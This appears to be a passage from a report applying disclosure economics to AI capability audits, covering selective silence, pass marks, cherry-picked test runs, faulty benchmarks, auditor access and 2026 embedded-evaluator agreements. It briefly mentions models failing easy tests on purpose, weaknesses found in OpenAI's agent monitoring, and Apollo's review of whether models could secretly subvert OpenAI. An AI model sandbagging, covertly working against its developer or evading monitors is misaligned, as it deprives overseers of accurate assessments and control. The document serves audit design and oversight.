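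Let p be the probability that a developer knows its model's quality. Out of all developers, a share 1 − p don't know and therefore have nothing to publish. Their models average 0.50. Of those that know, the ones below a cutoff t keep quiet. They make up a share p × t of all developers, and their models average t / 2. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value silence at the average across both. A developer exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between publishing and silence, so t must equal the value of silence:

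t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

Multiplying out gives the quadratic equation

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

and its positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

Substituting this into the shares shows that a proportion √(1 − p) of all developers stay silent, and that a proportion 1 − √(1 − p) of the silent developers are hiding something.

| Probability that the developer knows (p) | Cutoff, and value of silence (t) | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding something |
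|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If half of developers know their models, most of the silent ones don't, and a reader should mark a silent developer down only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.41. If 99% know, the reader's estimate falls to 0.09, nearly as low as in full unraveling, even though the models of the 1% that truly don't know are worth 0.50 on average. These figures assume that quality is evenly spread. Even without that assumption, the more plausible it is that a developer doesn't know its model, the less readers mark down those that know and say nothing.

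A developer's later disclosures sometimes reveal that it was withholding a result. Jung and Kwon describe a case where investors learn bad news about a company from another source. If managers then release information that makes the news look less bad, investors can tell that the managers already had it. In the example with p = 0.5, a developer whose model is worth 0.35 stays silent. If an outside researcher's findings then lower readers' estimate to 0.20, the developer gains by publishing its result of 0.35. An auditor should ask for the date of the test, which will show whether the developer had the result while it was silent.

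Dates also matter because knowledge goes stale. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, study people who each observed a changing situation accurately but at different times. If people can pay to certify how recent their information is, those with fresh information may do so, while those with sufficiently old information keep quiet. They also warn about "stale consensus", in which forecasters agree because all their information is old. A developer and an auditor could agree about a model because both relied on last spring's attack tools.

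In Dye's model a developer either has the information or doesn't, but a large company can hold records that the people who decide on announcements don't yet understand. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems, OpenAI had records of what its agents had done but had not yet connected them with the attack. To interpret OpenAI's silence that week, an observer would have had to ask whether the people who decide on announcements knew, and they did not know for another four days. p also varies from one ability to another. If a developer has run hundreds of hacking tests and no virology tests, its silence about hacking is more suspicious than its silence about virology.

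### Silence because publishing is costly

A developer may also keep a good result to itself because publishing it would help a competitor or an attacker. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, bring this explanation and Dye's into one theory. Each sender faces a cost of disclosure, c, that it knows and readers don't. Not having the information counts as an infinite cost. If V is the value that readers place on silence, a sender publishes when q − c is at least V, and so

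V = average of q among senders with q < V + c

The older models are special cases. If the cost is always zero, full unraveling follows. If it is zero with probability p and infinite otherwise, the model is Dye's, which gives the table above. If it is a fixed amount c and quality is evenly spread, a developer at the cutoff t gets t − c by publishing and t / 2 by staying silent. The two are equal at the cutoff, so t = 2c. A cost of 0.10 therefore keeps every developer below 0.20 silent, including those between 0.10 and 0.20, whose models are better than readers assume.

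The market for lemons also fits this model. An owner who keeps a car is like a sender who publishes, because the payoff depends on true quality. An owner who sells is like a sender who stays silent, because each gets the same payoff as everyone else who makes that choice. The same calculation brings both the price of used cars and readers' opinion of silence down to zero.

If the cost of publishing varies, some developers will publish poor results and some will withhold good ones. Neither Dye's model nor a fixed cost allows this. Bertomeu and colleagues find this pattern in company managers' voluntary earnings forecasts. They analysed 19,060 yearly observations and compared each forecast with what stock analysts expected. On average, the forecasts were 0.21 standard deviations better than expected, but many were worse. The estimated cost of publishing averaged 1.8 in the same units, with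 a standard deviation of 4.0. If costs follow a bell curve, as the estimate assumes, publishing would bring a net benefit about a third of the time.

Those numbers come from ordinary companies, and they assume that the cost of disclosing news doesn't depend on what the news is. The paper shows that if it does, the data are not enough to determine how large the costs are. For AI developers it probably does, because a detailed account of a model's skill at cyberattack is more useful to attackers when the skill is greater. The qualitative results apply better to AI developers. Higher costs reduce disclosure, and greater uncertainty about quality increases it. Greater uncertainty about the costs themselves reduces disclosure when costs are low or the uncertainty is already large. A reader who can't tell what publishing would cost a developer should therefore judge its silence less harshly.

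The theory doesn't always predict a single outcome, because full disclosure and partial silence can both be stable in the same market. Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the outcome with the least disclosure. They also describe how a sender could prove that it knows nothing by publicly spending as much as an average firm is worth. No informed sender would gain by doing the same, but the ignorant sender would be left with nothing, so a developer is unlikely to try it.

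### How ignorance affects who gets audited

When a developer does not know what its model can do, its silence is not a reason for suspicion, and it cannot use an audit selectively. A relying party therefore learns nothing about the model from the developer's decision, but it can generalise from the audit results.

Suppose an insurer has audit results for 30 models and wants to estimate the quality of 70 unaudited ones. If developers knew their models' quality and only those with models above 0.70 came forward, the audited models would average about 0.85 and the others about 0.35, so an insurer who assumed the two groups were alike would badly overestimate the 70. If developers knew nothing about their models' quality and decided by the size of the fee, both groups would average 0.50, and the 30 results would be a fair guide to the rest. Other kinds of selection could still distort the comparison.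 For example, large companies may find it easier to pay for audits and may also build more capable models.

An ignorant developer has its own reason to volunteer for an audit. With p at 0.9, readers value its silence at 0.24, but its model is worth 0.50 on average. By agreeing in advance to publish whatever the auditor finds, it can expect to gain 0.26, less the cost of the audit. As ignorant developers leave the silent group, readers value the remaining members less, and unraveling starts again. A cheap, public audit can therefore make it harder for developers who know their models are weak to pass as ignorant by staying silent.

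This works only if the developer does not know what its model can do when it agrees to the audit. If it can test the model privately first and call the auditor only after a good result, it is an informed seller again, and relying parties should treat it as one. It might also decide not to test at all, which the law may have to address. A commitment made before training ends that covers every later model is the hardest to time around a good result, because no one yet knows what those models will do.

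### When a safe developer has nothing to show

So far we have assumed that the developer wants its model to score well. When the capability is dangerous, the developer would prefer the auditor to find nothing, and only a developer with an unfavorable result can prove it. A break-in to a well-defended system is hard evidence of the capability, because others can check it and a model without the skill could not produce it. Failed attempts don't prove that a model lacks the skill, since a dangerous model can fail too.

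Jiang describes evidence in terms of who can pass for whom. When customers want an ability, a developer whose model lacks it cannot pass for one whose model has it, so the capable developers publish and readers correctly infer that the other models lack the ability. But when a capability is dangerous, a developer whose model has it can pass for one whose model lacks it by leaving out the tests in which the model succeeded. Developers of harmless models then cannot distinguish themselves, so unraveling never starts.

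Suppose again that 20% of models have the capability, but that every developer now knows whether its own model does. Developers of dangerous models could prove that their models have the capability but prefer not to, while developers of harmless models want to prove that theirs lack it but can't. They all offer a null result, meaning that they show no verifiable success, so the relying party's confidence that a given model is harmless stays at 80%. Even when developers are fully informed, the obstacle to an inability claim, the claim that a model cannot do something, is the lack of evidence.

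The theory of Bertomeu and colleagues allows for this case, because the chance that a sender has something to show can depend on what it is selling. For a harmless model that chance is zero, so Dye's table does not apply to dangerous capabilities. In this example every developer is silent and 20% of them are hiding something, whereas the table's row for p = 0.9 would wrongly put that share at 68%.

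Even a long record of failures may be selective. Jiang's main example is a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to outside investors, then shows them its recent returns. The investors don't know when trading began, so a record of any length might leave out a bad start. Similarly, when a developer publishes 500 failed hacking attempts, readers can't tell whether it left out one that worked. An auditor who makes the attempts or has access to complete logs removes that doubt, but readers may still doubt whether the attempts were good enough.

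Developers do announce dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview. In the simplest model, neither company would have made its announcement. Such announcements can occur in a model where the cost of publishing varies, because that cost may be negative, for instance if a developer expects a penalty for concealment. Skill at finding flaws also appeals to customers who defend computer systems, and a company may be following its own safety policy.

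A developer that publishes unfavourable results deserves some credit, but those results are limited evidence about what else it has found. Jiang describes a model by Dziuda (2011) in which some senders are always honest, and strategic senders imitate them by including some unfavourable evidence because this makes readers less suspicious. A developer that publishes an alarming result on cyberattacks could therefore still have an alarming result on biology.

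### Agreeing to an audit as a signal

A developer that can't prove its model lacks a dangerous capability can still take a step that would be risky if the model had it, such as letting in a capable auditor. Suppose the audit has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning it finds the capability in 60% of the models that have it. The developer would lose 100 if the audit found the capability, and it gains goodwill worth 15 by agreeing to the audit. The base rate is still 20%. The developer's expected loss then depends on what it believes about its model and how often such beliefs are right.

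| How often developers' beliefs are right | Expected loss if the developer thinks the model is harmless | Expected loss if the developer thinks the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 70% | 6 | 22 |
| 95% | 1 | 50 |

If developers' beliefs about their models are right 70% of the time, a developer that thinks its model is harmless still has a 10% chance of being wrong. It expects to lose about 6 from an audit, so it accepts. A developer that thinks its model is dangerous has only a 37% chance of being right, but this raises its expected loss to 22, so it refuses. Before the auditor runs any tests, the relying party can therefore raise its confidence that a model is harmless from 80% to 90% if the developer accepts, or lower it to 63% if the developer refuses.

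At 50%, developers are only guessing. They all expect to lose 12 and all agree to the audit, so their agreement carries no information, and only the audit itself can provide any. A refusal can also have innocent causes, such as a fear of leaked secrets, so the example justifies a fall to 63% but no further.

The difficulty of the test matters just as much. If the audit finds the capability in only 5% of the models that have it, even a developer who thinks its model is dangerous, and whose beliefs are right 95% of the time, expects to lose only about 4. So every developer volunteers, and nearly all of them pass. Before crediting a developer for agreeing to an audit, a relying party has to find out which test the developer agreed to and who chose that test.

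## Choosing the test and the pass mark

A developer that picks its own test has reason to pick an easy one, even if it does not know how good its model is. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) prove this in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* for a seller who at first knows no more than the buyers do. A developer is in roughly that position before its first serious evaluation of a new model.

### How secrecy about the test leads to easy tests

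In their model, the seller privately chooses a test, which produces either a verifiable result or a null result. The seller then publishes the result or claims to have none, and as in Dye's model, buyers can't check that claim. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth, given what they have seen. They find out which test the seller chose only if the seller publishes.

If buyers could always see which test the seller chose, the seller would have no reason to prefer one test to another. Buyers would allow for failures the seller might be hiding, so the average price would equal the average quality under any test. The seller would therefore skip testing if it cost anything.

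This changes when the seller can choose the test in secret. Suppose buyers expect the seller to take test A and therefore value silence at 0.45, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, but would value it at only 0.40 if they knew the seller had taken test B. A seller who secretly switches to B can disclose good results and be valued accordingly, or stay silent about bad ones and still be valued at 0.45. The seller gains by switching, so buyers can't go on expecting A. The only test they can keep expecting is the one that gives silence the lowest value. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle.

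Encouragingly, the principle implies that sellers prefer accurate tests that rarely produce null results, since such tests lower the value of silence. But sellers gain nothing from detail about results they would publish anyway, because the value of silence depends only on the results they hide. A seller can therefore merge every publishable score into a single "pass" without changing that value. If a pass/fail test is cheaper or more dependable than a detailed one, sellers will use it. They will set the pass mark at the value of silence, so a product passes if it is even slightly better than buyers assume a silent seller's product to be.

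### Calculating the pass mark

Suppose that a model's quality can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that half of tests yield a null result regardless of quality. If the pass mark is x, the silent developers are the half with null results, whose models average ½, and a further share x/2 that failed, whose models average x/2. Readers therefore value silence at

N = (½ × ½ + x/2 × x/2) / (½ + x/2) = (1 + x²) / (2(1 + x))

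The developer's pass mark is the x that makes N smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

At that mark N is also 0.41, the same as Dye's threshold when half of developers know their models.

A regulator would prefer readers' estimates to follow true quality as closely as possible. One measure of this is the variance of the estimates, which is zero if readers value every model alike and rises as they tell models apart. A pass/fail test produces only two estimates. Readers value a model that passes at P = (1 + x)/2 and a silent developer's model at N, and the average of all estimates is ½. The variance is then

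(P − ½) × (½ − N) = x²(1 − x) / (4(1 + x))

This is largest when

x² + x − 1 = 0, so x = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.62

The variance is 0.0178 at the developer's mark and 0.0225 at the higher one, an increase of about 27%.

The lower mark does badly because readers overvalue models that only just pass. With a mark of 0.41, a model worth 0.45 passes and readers value it at 0.71, although its worth is much closer to the 0.41 they assign to silence. With a mark of 0.62, readers value a pass at 0.81 and silence at 0.43. The mark is halfway between those two values, so readers assign every model with a test result whichever value is closer to its true worth.

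Developers would not voluntarily keep to the higher mark. If readers expected a mark of 0.62, a developer could raise its average valuation from 0.50 to 0.51 by secretly taking a test with a mark of 0.43. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore favour a compulsory minimum standard. They find that when testing is costly, a minimum slightly above the mark sellers would choose themselves gives buyers better information and saves money because fewer sellers take the test.

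More reliable tests make the problem worse. If only 10% of tests yield a null result, the developer's pass mark falls to 0.24. The most informative mark is 0.54, which would raise the variance by about 65%.

Raising the pass mark still achieves less than changing what readers can see. The table uses the original example, with half of tests yielding a null result.

| What readers see | Share of the variance in quality that their estimates capture |
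|---|---|
| Pass or silence, with the developer's mark of 0.41 | 21% |
| Pass or silence, with a mark of 0.62 | 27% |
| Exact scores, which the developer may hide | 31% |
| Exact scores and null results, all published by the auditor | 50% |

Half is the most that any rule could achieve here, because half of the tests reveal nothing.

Many developers have some idea of how good their model is before they choose a test. DeMarzo and colleagues extend their analysis to sellers who have privately received good or bad news. In outcomes where the two groups choose different tests, sellers with bad news follow the minimum principle, while sellers with good news choose a test just hard enough that the first group would rather not attempt it. Buyers can then learn from a pass on a hard test both about the product and that the seller was confident. However, a developer can try several tests privately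 and then name the hardest one its model passed. A relying party should therefore give credit for a hard test only if the developer committed to it before running it.

### When somebody else designs the test

Having a certifier design the test removes the developer's bias but may introduce another. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a monopoly certifier sets a higher pass mark than sellers would and tests fewer of them. In their numerical example, 30% of sellers take the certifier's test, compared with 47% when sellers design their own.

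Other economics papers make different assumptions about what the seller knows. In Lizzeri (1999), *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, the seller knows its own quality. The seller has no private information about its quality in Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues (2022), *How to Sell Hard Information*, or in Asseyer and Weksler (2024), *Certification Design with Common Values*. In Rosar (2017), *Test design under voluntary participation*, the seller has an imperfect idea of its quality.

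| Model | What the seller knows at the start | Who designs the test | What buyers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMarzo and colleagues | No more than buyers | The seller | That some products exceed a low mark |
| Lizzeri | Its own quality | A monopoly certifier | Only whether quality meets a minimal standard |
| Ali and colleagues | No more than buyers | A certifier that wants dependable revenue | A noisy score, if the seller publishes it |
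| Asseyer and Weksler | No more than buyers | A monopoly certifier, compared with a regulator | Test results for only some products under the certifier, and more overall under the regulator |
| Rosar | Its quality, imperfectly | Someone who wants to learn the truth | That a product which passes is good, with some doubt about the rest |

Lizzeri's certifier can earn a great deal while revealing almost nothing. If buyers assume that any product without a certificate is the worst possible, every seller in the example above would buy a certificate stating only that its product is not the worst, and would pay nearly 0.50, the average value, for it. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

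Ali and colleagues explain why a certifier might deliberately use an inaccurate test. In their simplest example, an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. A certifier can count on revenue of about 0.25 with a perfect test, and about 0.32 with a test that gives roughly a quarter of the worthless assets scores between 0.5 and 1, the range in which all the valuable assets score. Revenue rises because more sellers have a score they will pay to publish.

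A precise test can also leave buyers less well informed than a coarse one. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, sellers will pay a lot for a precise test, so the certifier charges a high fee and only some sellers buy. As in Dye's market, buyers then cannot be sure why a seller is silent. A regulator can help buyers by merging all the results below some level into one, which lowers the fee until every seller takes the test and buyers would treat silence as a bad sign. The paper cites Energy Star, a simple American label for efficient appliances that covers 96% of the dishwasher market. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) contrasts that voluntary label with EnergyGuide, a compulsory one that gives exact energy use. A simple grade may therefore suit a voluntary audit, while a compulsory audit can report exact scores because developers cannot opt out.

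Most of these results depend on sellers being able to hide the test's findings, so they apply much less to an auditor such as SecureBio, which publishes its own report.

### Whether a test without false positives can support an inability claim

Rosar's optimal test has only two results, pass and fail. It may fail a good product but never passes a bad one, so a pass proves the product is good. Such a test would be ideal for supporting a claim that a model lacks a capability, if anyone could build one.

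An earlier working paper by Rosar and Schulte (2011), *Imperfect private information and the design of information-generating mechanisms*, explains the reasoning with an example close to AI. A government agency wants to know whether some software is secure. A thorough assessment requires the source code, which the producer may refuse to hand over. Even the producer doesn't know about every bug. The result will be public, and the producer prefers steady sales to a gamble on very high or very low ones.

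A producer with no private information refuses every informative test, because testing would add risk without changing its average reputation. If the producer knows its quality perfectly, unraveling reveals that quality in full. Between these extremes, the designer has to attract producers who doubt their product by making failure weaker evidence of low quality. Suppose half of products are good and the test passes 70% of the good ones and none of the bad. A product that fails still has a 23% chance of being good, compared with zero if the test were perfect.

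Auditors can get close to this design for abilities that customers want, because a genuine success on a hard new problem shows that the model has the skill.

For an inability claim, a "good" model is one that lacks the dangerous capability, and a false positive is a capable model that gets a clean result. A test without false positives would have to detect every capable model, which means a sensitivity of 100%. No auditor can show that a test does this, because test results give only a lower bound on a model's ability. If 20% of models have the capability, a clean result raises confidence that a model lacks it from 80% to 91% when sensitivity is 60%, and to 99% when sensitivity is 95%. A clean result on a capability test therefore always leaves some doubt, whereas Rosar's test leaves doubt only about products that fail.

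An auditor could try to imitate Rosar's test by refusing to clear any model that can do a much easier task than the one in question. For example, it might certify that a model cannot break into a hardened browser only if the model fails beginners' hacking puzzles. Few dangerous models would pass, but many harmless ones would fail. This works only if every model with the harder skill also has the easier one, and the precursor tests that Barnett and Thiergart question rely on a similar assumption. The model must also not be failing the easy puzzles on purpose. Even then, the method could clear only weak models. Claude Mythos Preview would not qualify because it has a perfect Cybench score, whatever its limits on harder tasks.

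A developer can more easily show that a model has a wanted ability if the pass mark is low, and that it lacks a dangerous capability if the tasks are so hard that even a model with that capability would fail them. An auditor can guard against overly hard tasks by using a positive control: a person or another model known to have the capability attempts the same tasks. If the control also fails, the test could not have detected the capability.

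### Showing only the best of several tries

Suppose a bad model passes a test 20% of the time. If its developer can take the test five times in private, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one pass to show is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Suppose also that a good model passes 80% of the time and that half of all models are good. A pass on a single, agreed attempt raises a reader's confidence that the model is good from 50% to 80%. A pass picked from five private attempts raises it only to 60%, because nearly every good model and two thirds of the bad ones will pass at least once in five attempts.

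Repeated testing is useful as long as the developer shows every result. If readers see all five results and require at least three passes, a bad model succeeds 6% of the time and a good one 94%, so confidence rises to 94%. These figures assume that the results are independent. Repeated runs of one model on the same questions are usually less independent than that, while five different versions of the model, or five different tests, come closer.

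When the test is for a dangerous capability, the developer instead selects a result in which the model failed to show it. If each test has a sensitivity of 60%, a developer with a dangerous model has a 92% chance of getting at least one clean result in five private tries. Publishing that result should raise a reader's confidence that the model is harmless only from 80% to 81%. If an auditor ran all five tests and all were clean, confidence would rise above 99%, again assuming independence. That assumption is particularly doubtful here, because one weakness in the auditor's methods could make all five tests miss the capability.

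*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) analyses a seller who can secretly buy several reports and show only the good ones. Its example is a plot of land that may have sinkholes or loose soil. A good report on either is enough to prove that the land can support a house. A taller building requires both reports to be good, so if the seller shows only one, buyers may conclude that the other was bad and value the land at nothing.

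One real success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a claim that it can't is true only if the model fails by every route. A relying party that sees clean results for four methods of attack and nothing for a fifth should therefore ask about the fifth. The developer may be hiding a success or may never have run the test, and in either case the audit doesn't support the claim of inability.

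The effect of a pass mark also depends on what each attempt costs. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) study a regulator who sets a p-value threshold, a standard of statistical evidence, for approving a company's product. The company has private beliefs about the product and decides whether to submit data, so the threshold affects both who applies and who passes. For example, if approval is worth 100 and each attempt costs 10, a product with a 20% chance of passing is worth submitting, but one with a 5% chance is not. When rerunning an AI test costs almost nothing, even a 5% chance is worth taking, so a strict threshold no longer discourages bad applicants.

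Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Developers use its rankings in their publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few large companies could test many versions privately and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release. The study also estimates that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. This gave the large companies more data to tune their models to voters' tastes.

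The site's operators replied that the study contained factual errors and that its simulation of the effect of private testing was flawed. They said that every developer was welcome to submit models and that they published scores only for versions the developer released.

Publishing only the released version's score is not enough to remove the bias. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone. Basing the published rating only on votes cast after the developer has chosen its version removes this overestimate. But the rating could still overstate how useful the model is elsewhere, because the developer may have chosen the version that best suits this site.

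### Faulty tests

A test can also mislead because its answers or its grading are wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems for models to fix, with automatic tests that check each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

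Those 82 problems are about 16% of the set. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved all 500 would score only 84%. Suppose a hacking test had the same proportion of faulty tasks, and a score of 50% counted as dangerous. A model that really solved 55% of the tasks would score about 46%, and the auditor would wrongly report that it was below the danger threshold.

Seeing the problems in training can raise a model's score. If the test also rejects some correct solutions, a model that memorized the official solution may pass while one that found a different correct solution fails, so the score can reflect memorization more than skill.

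OpenAI audited the problems that models were failing, so its figure of 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. Auditing failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers, but not tests that accept wrong ones, since those produce passes. An auditor checking a benchmark should therefore also examine a random sample of passes.

Tests written by experts can also contain errors. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of them. Scores on the old and new versions are not comparable, even for the same model.

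Faulty tests also give developers an excuse for withholding bad scores. If everyone knows a benchmark is unreliable, a developer that scores badly on it can plausibly say it has no meaningful result, as sellers do in DeMarzo and colleagues' model. Repairing the benchmark weakens that excuse, so a developer's silence becomes stronger evidence of a bad score.

### What to decide before seeing results

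An auditor who chooses the test after seeing some results can introduce the same distortions as a developer, even unintentionally. The auditor should write down the following choices before the first run and can commit to them with a hash, as with a sealed forecast.

- The claim, and whether it is that the model can do something or that it can't.
- The tasks, including the exact version of any public benchmark, and the positive control. If the control fails, the auditor should report a null result and not an inability.
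- The pass mark and the reason for it. The auditor should still report the score, because a bare "pass" hides whether the model only just reached the mark.
- The number of attempts and the versions of the model that will take the test, along with a rule for combining the results. Any earlier attempts by the developer on the same test belong in the count.
- What makes a run invalid, such as a crash or a refusal, and whether the auditor will repeat it. Without such a rule, it is tempting to repeat only the runs that went the wrong way.
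- How to handle tasks that turn out to be faulty. Someone who doesn't know how the model answered should decide which ones to remove, and the auditor should publish the score with and without them.

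## Agreeing access, payment and the right to publish

An auditor who has written down the tasks and the pass mark still depends on the developer for access to the model, and often for permission to publish the findings. The two usually settle both in a private contract. The terms of several of these contracts became partly public in autumn 2026, and they differ considerably.

### Which error each kind of access reduces

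*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model by depth. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model queries and read its answers. With grey-box access, the auditor can also see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and can fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). With white-box access, the auditor can inspect and alter the calculations inside the model. An auditor could also learn things from the developer's records and staff that the model itself would not reveal.

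| What the auditor gets | Error that it makes less likely |
|---|---|
| The public interface, after release | Testing a version that customers never use |
| A model without safeguards | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
| The model's written reasoning | Mistaking underperformance for the limit of its ability |
| Word probabilities | Missing an ability that appears only rarely |
| Fine-tuning | Missing an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
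| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Missing an ability that later training has hidden |
| Training data and records | Testing in the wrong areas |
| The developer's own test results | Accepting a favourable selection, or repeating a mistake |
| Conversations with staff | Missing a problem that nobody has written down |

The public interface alone is a poor basis for an audit. Safeguards can hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave the auditor with too few results for a firm conclusion. Because the model is already available to the public, someone may also have used a dangerous capability before the auditor finds it.

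Access to word probabilities helps because auditors may need many samples to find a rare output. Suppose a model writes a particular dangerous instruction once in a thousand tries. After 200 tries, there is an 82% chance that the auditor has not seen it. With the probabilities, the auditor can calculate the one-in-a-thousand figure directly by multiplying the model's probability for each successive word. This works only if the auditor already has the text of the instruction. It is much less useful for a task like breaking into a network, which a model could do in many different ways.

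The length of an audit also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. But during a longer audit, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the auditor tested.

Deeper access creates risks for the developer. An outsider can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its design, and the methods an auditor finds for getting past safeguards would help attackers if they leaked. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. For example, they can let auditors run deeper tests through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers, or give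 them accounts that expire.

### When the developer can't say where to look

Access to a developer's records helps an auditor more when the developer doesn't know what its model can do. Suppose a model has one unexpected ability, equally likely to be in any of 20 areas, and the auditor has time to test five of them thoroughly. If the developer knows about the ability and is honest, it can name the area for the auditor to test, and its records would add nothing. If the developer doesn't know, the auditor has a 25% chance of choosing the right area. Training data and incident logs that ruled out ten areas would raise that chance to 50%.

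Written assurances lose value for the same reason. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is reassuring if the worry is that the developer is withholding a contrary result, but it is worth little if the developer never ran the relevant test.

Choosing the depth of access is difficult because the right choice may depend on capabilities the audit has not yet measured. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might suit a minor update, grey-box access a significant jump in capability, and white-box access a step change. But Anthropic learned how far Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skill had jumped only by testing it. An auditor could instead agree on moderate access at first, with a right to more if the early results are surprising.

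The outside review of the Hugging Face incident shows why the contract should allow extra time. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. If the review had ended on schedule, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete data.

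### What the four assurance levels take on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show a relying party how much confidence an audit of a company can support. At each higher level, the auditor sees more information and relies less on trust. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates in the table are rough, and the dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments beginning soon.

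| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about itself | Achievable now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
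| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor queries several versions of one system, with the safety filters on and off, and reads a limited amount of internal material. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff from different departments and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor may examine any system or decision and must be paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 would add unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records of what the company's computers have done, and might one day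 be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The levels differ mainly in how well the auditor could detect deception. They only partly address the problem of an honest developer that is wrong about its model. At AAL-2, repeating the company's tests might well expose a faulty setup, like the bug that limited how much text some of Anthropic's models could process. At AAL-4, tamper-evident records could prove that a developer ran the 500 failed hacking attempts it reported, but its conclusion would still be wrong if all 500 used a poor setup.

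Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-1 can't detect abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and they don't list this limit for the higher levels. More time and deeper access should help an auditor find such abilities, but the definitions of those levels don't guarantee that the auditor will. A relying party should therefore treat the level as a guide to how thoroughly the auditor could check the developer's account, and ask separately how hard the auditor tried to get the model to succeed.

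### What developers and assessors agreed in 2026

An embedded assessor works for a period on the developer's premises or in its systems, so has a better chance of noticing something the developer didn't think to mention. METR and Redwood tried this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Both had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

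On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

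Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. METR is the only one in the highest tier and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they get less access. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It also plans to assess the company's monitoring separately. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings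 of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four. They are set out below beside the two METR arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July to August) | METR at Anthropic (October) | Apollo at OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One from each | Six | Six, for four months |
| Scope | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about subversion by models |
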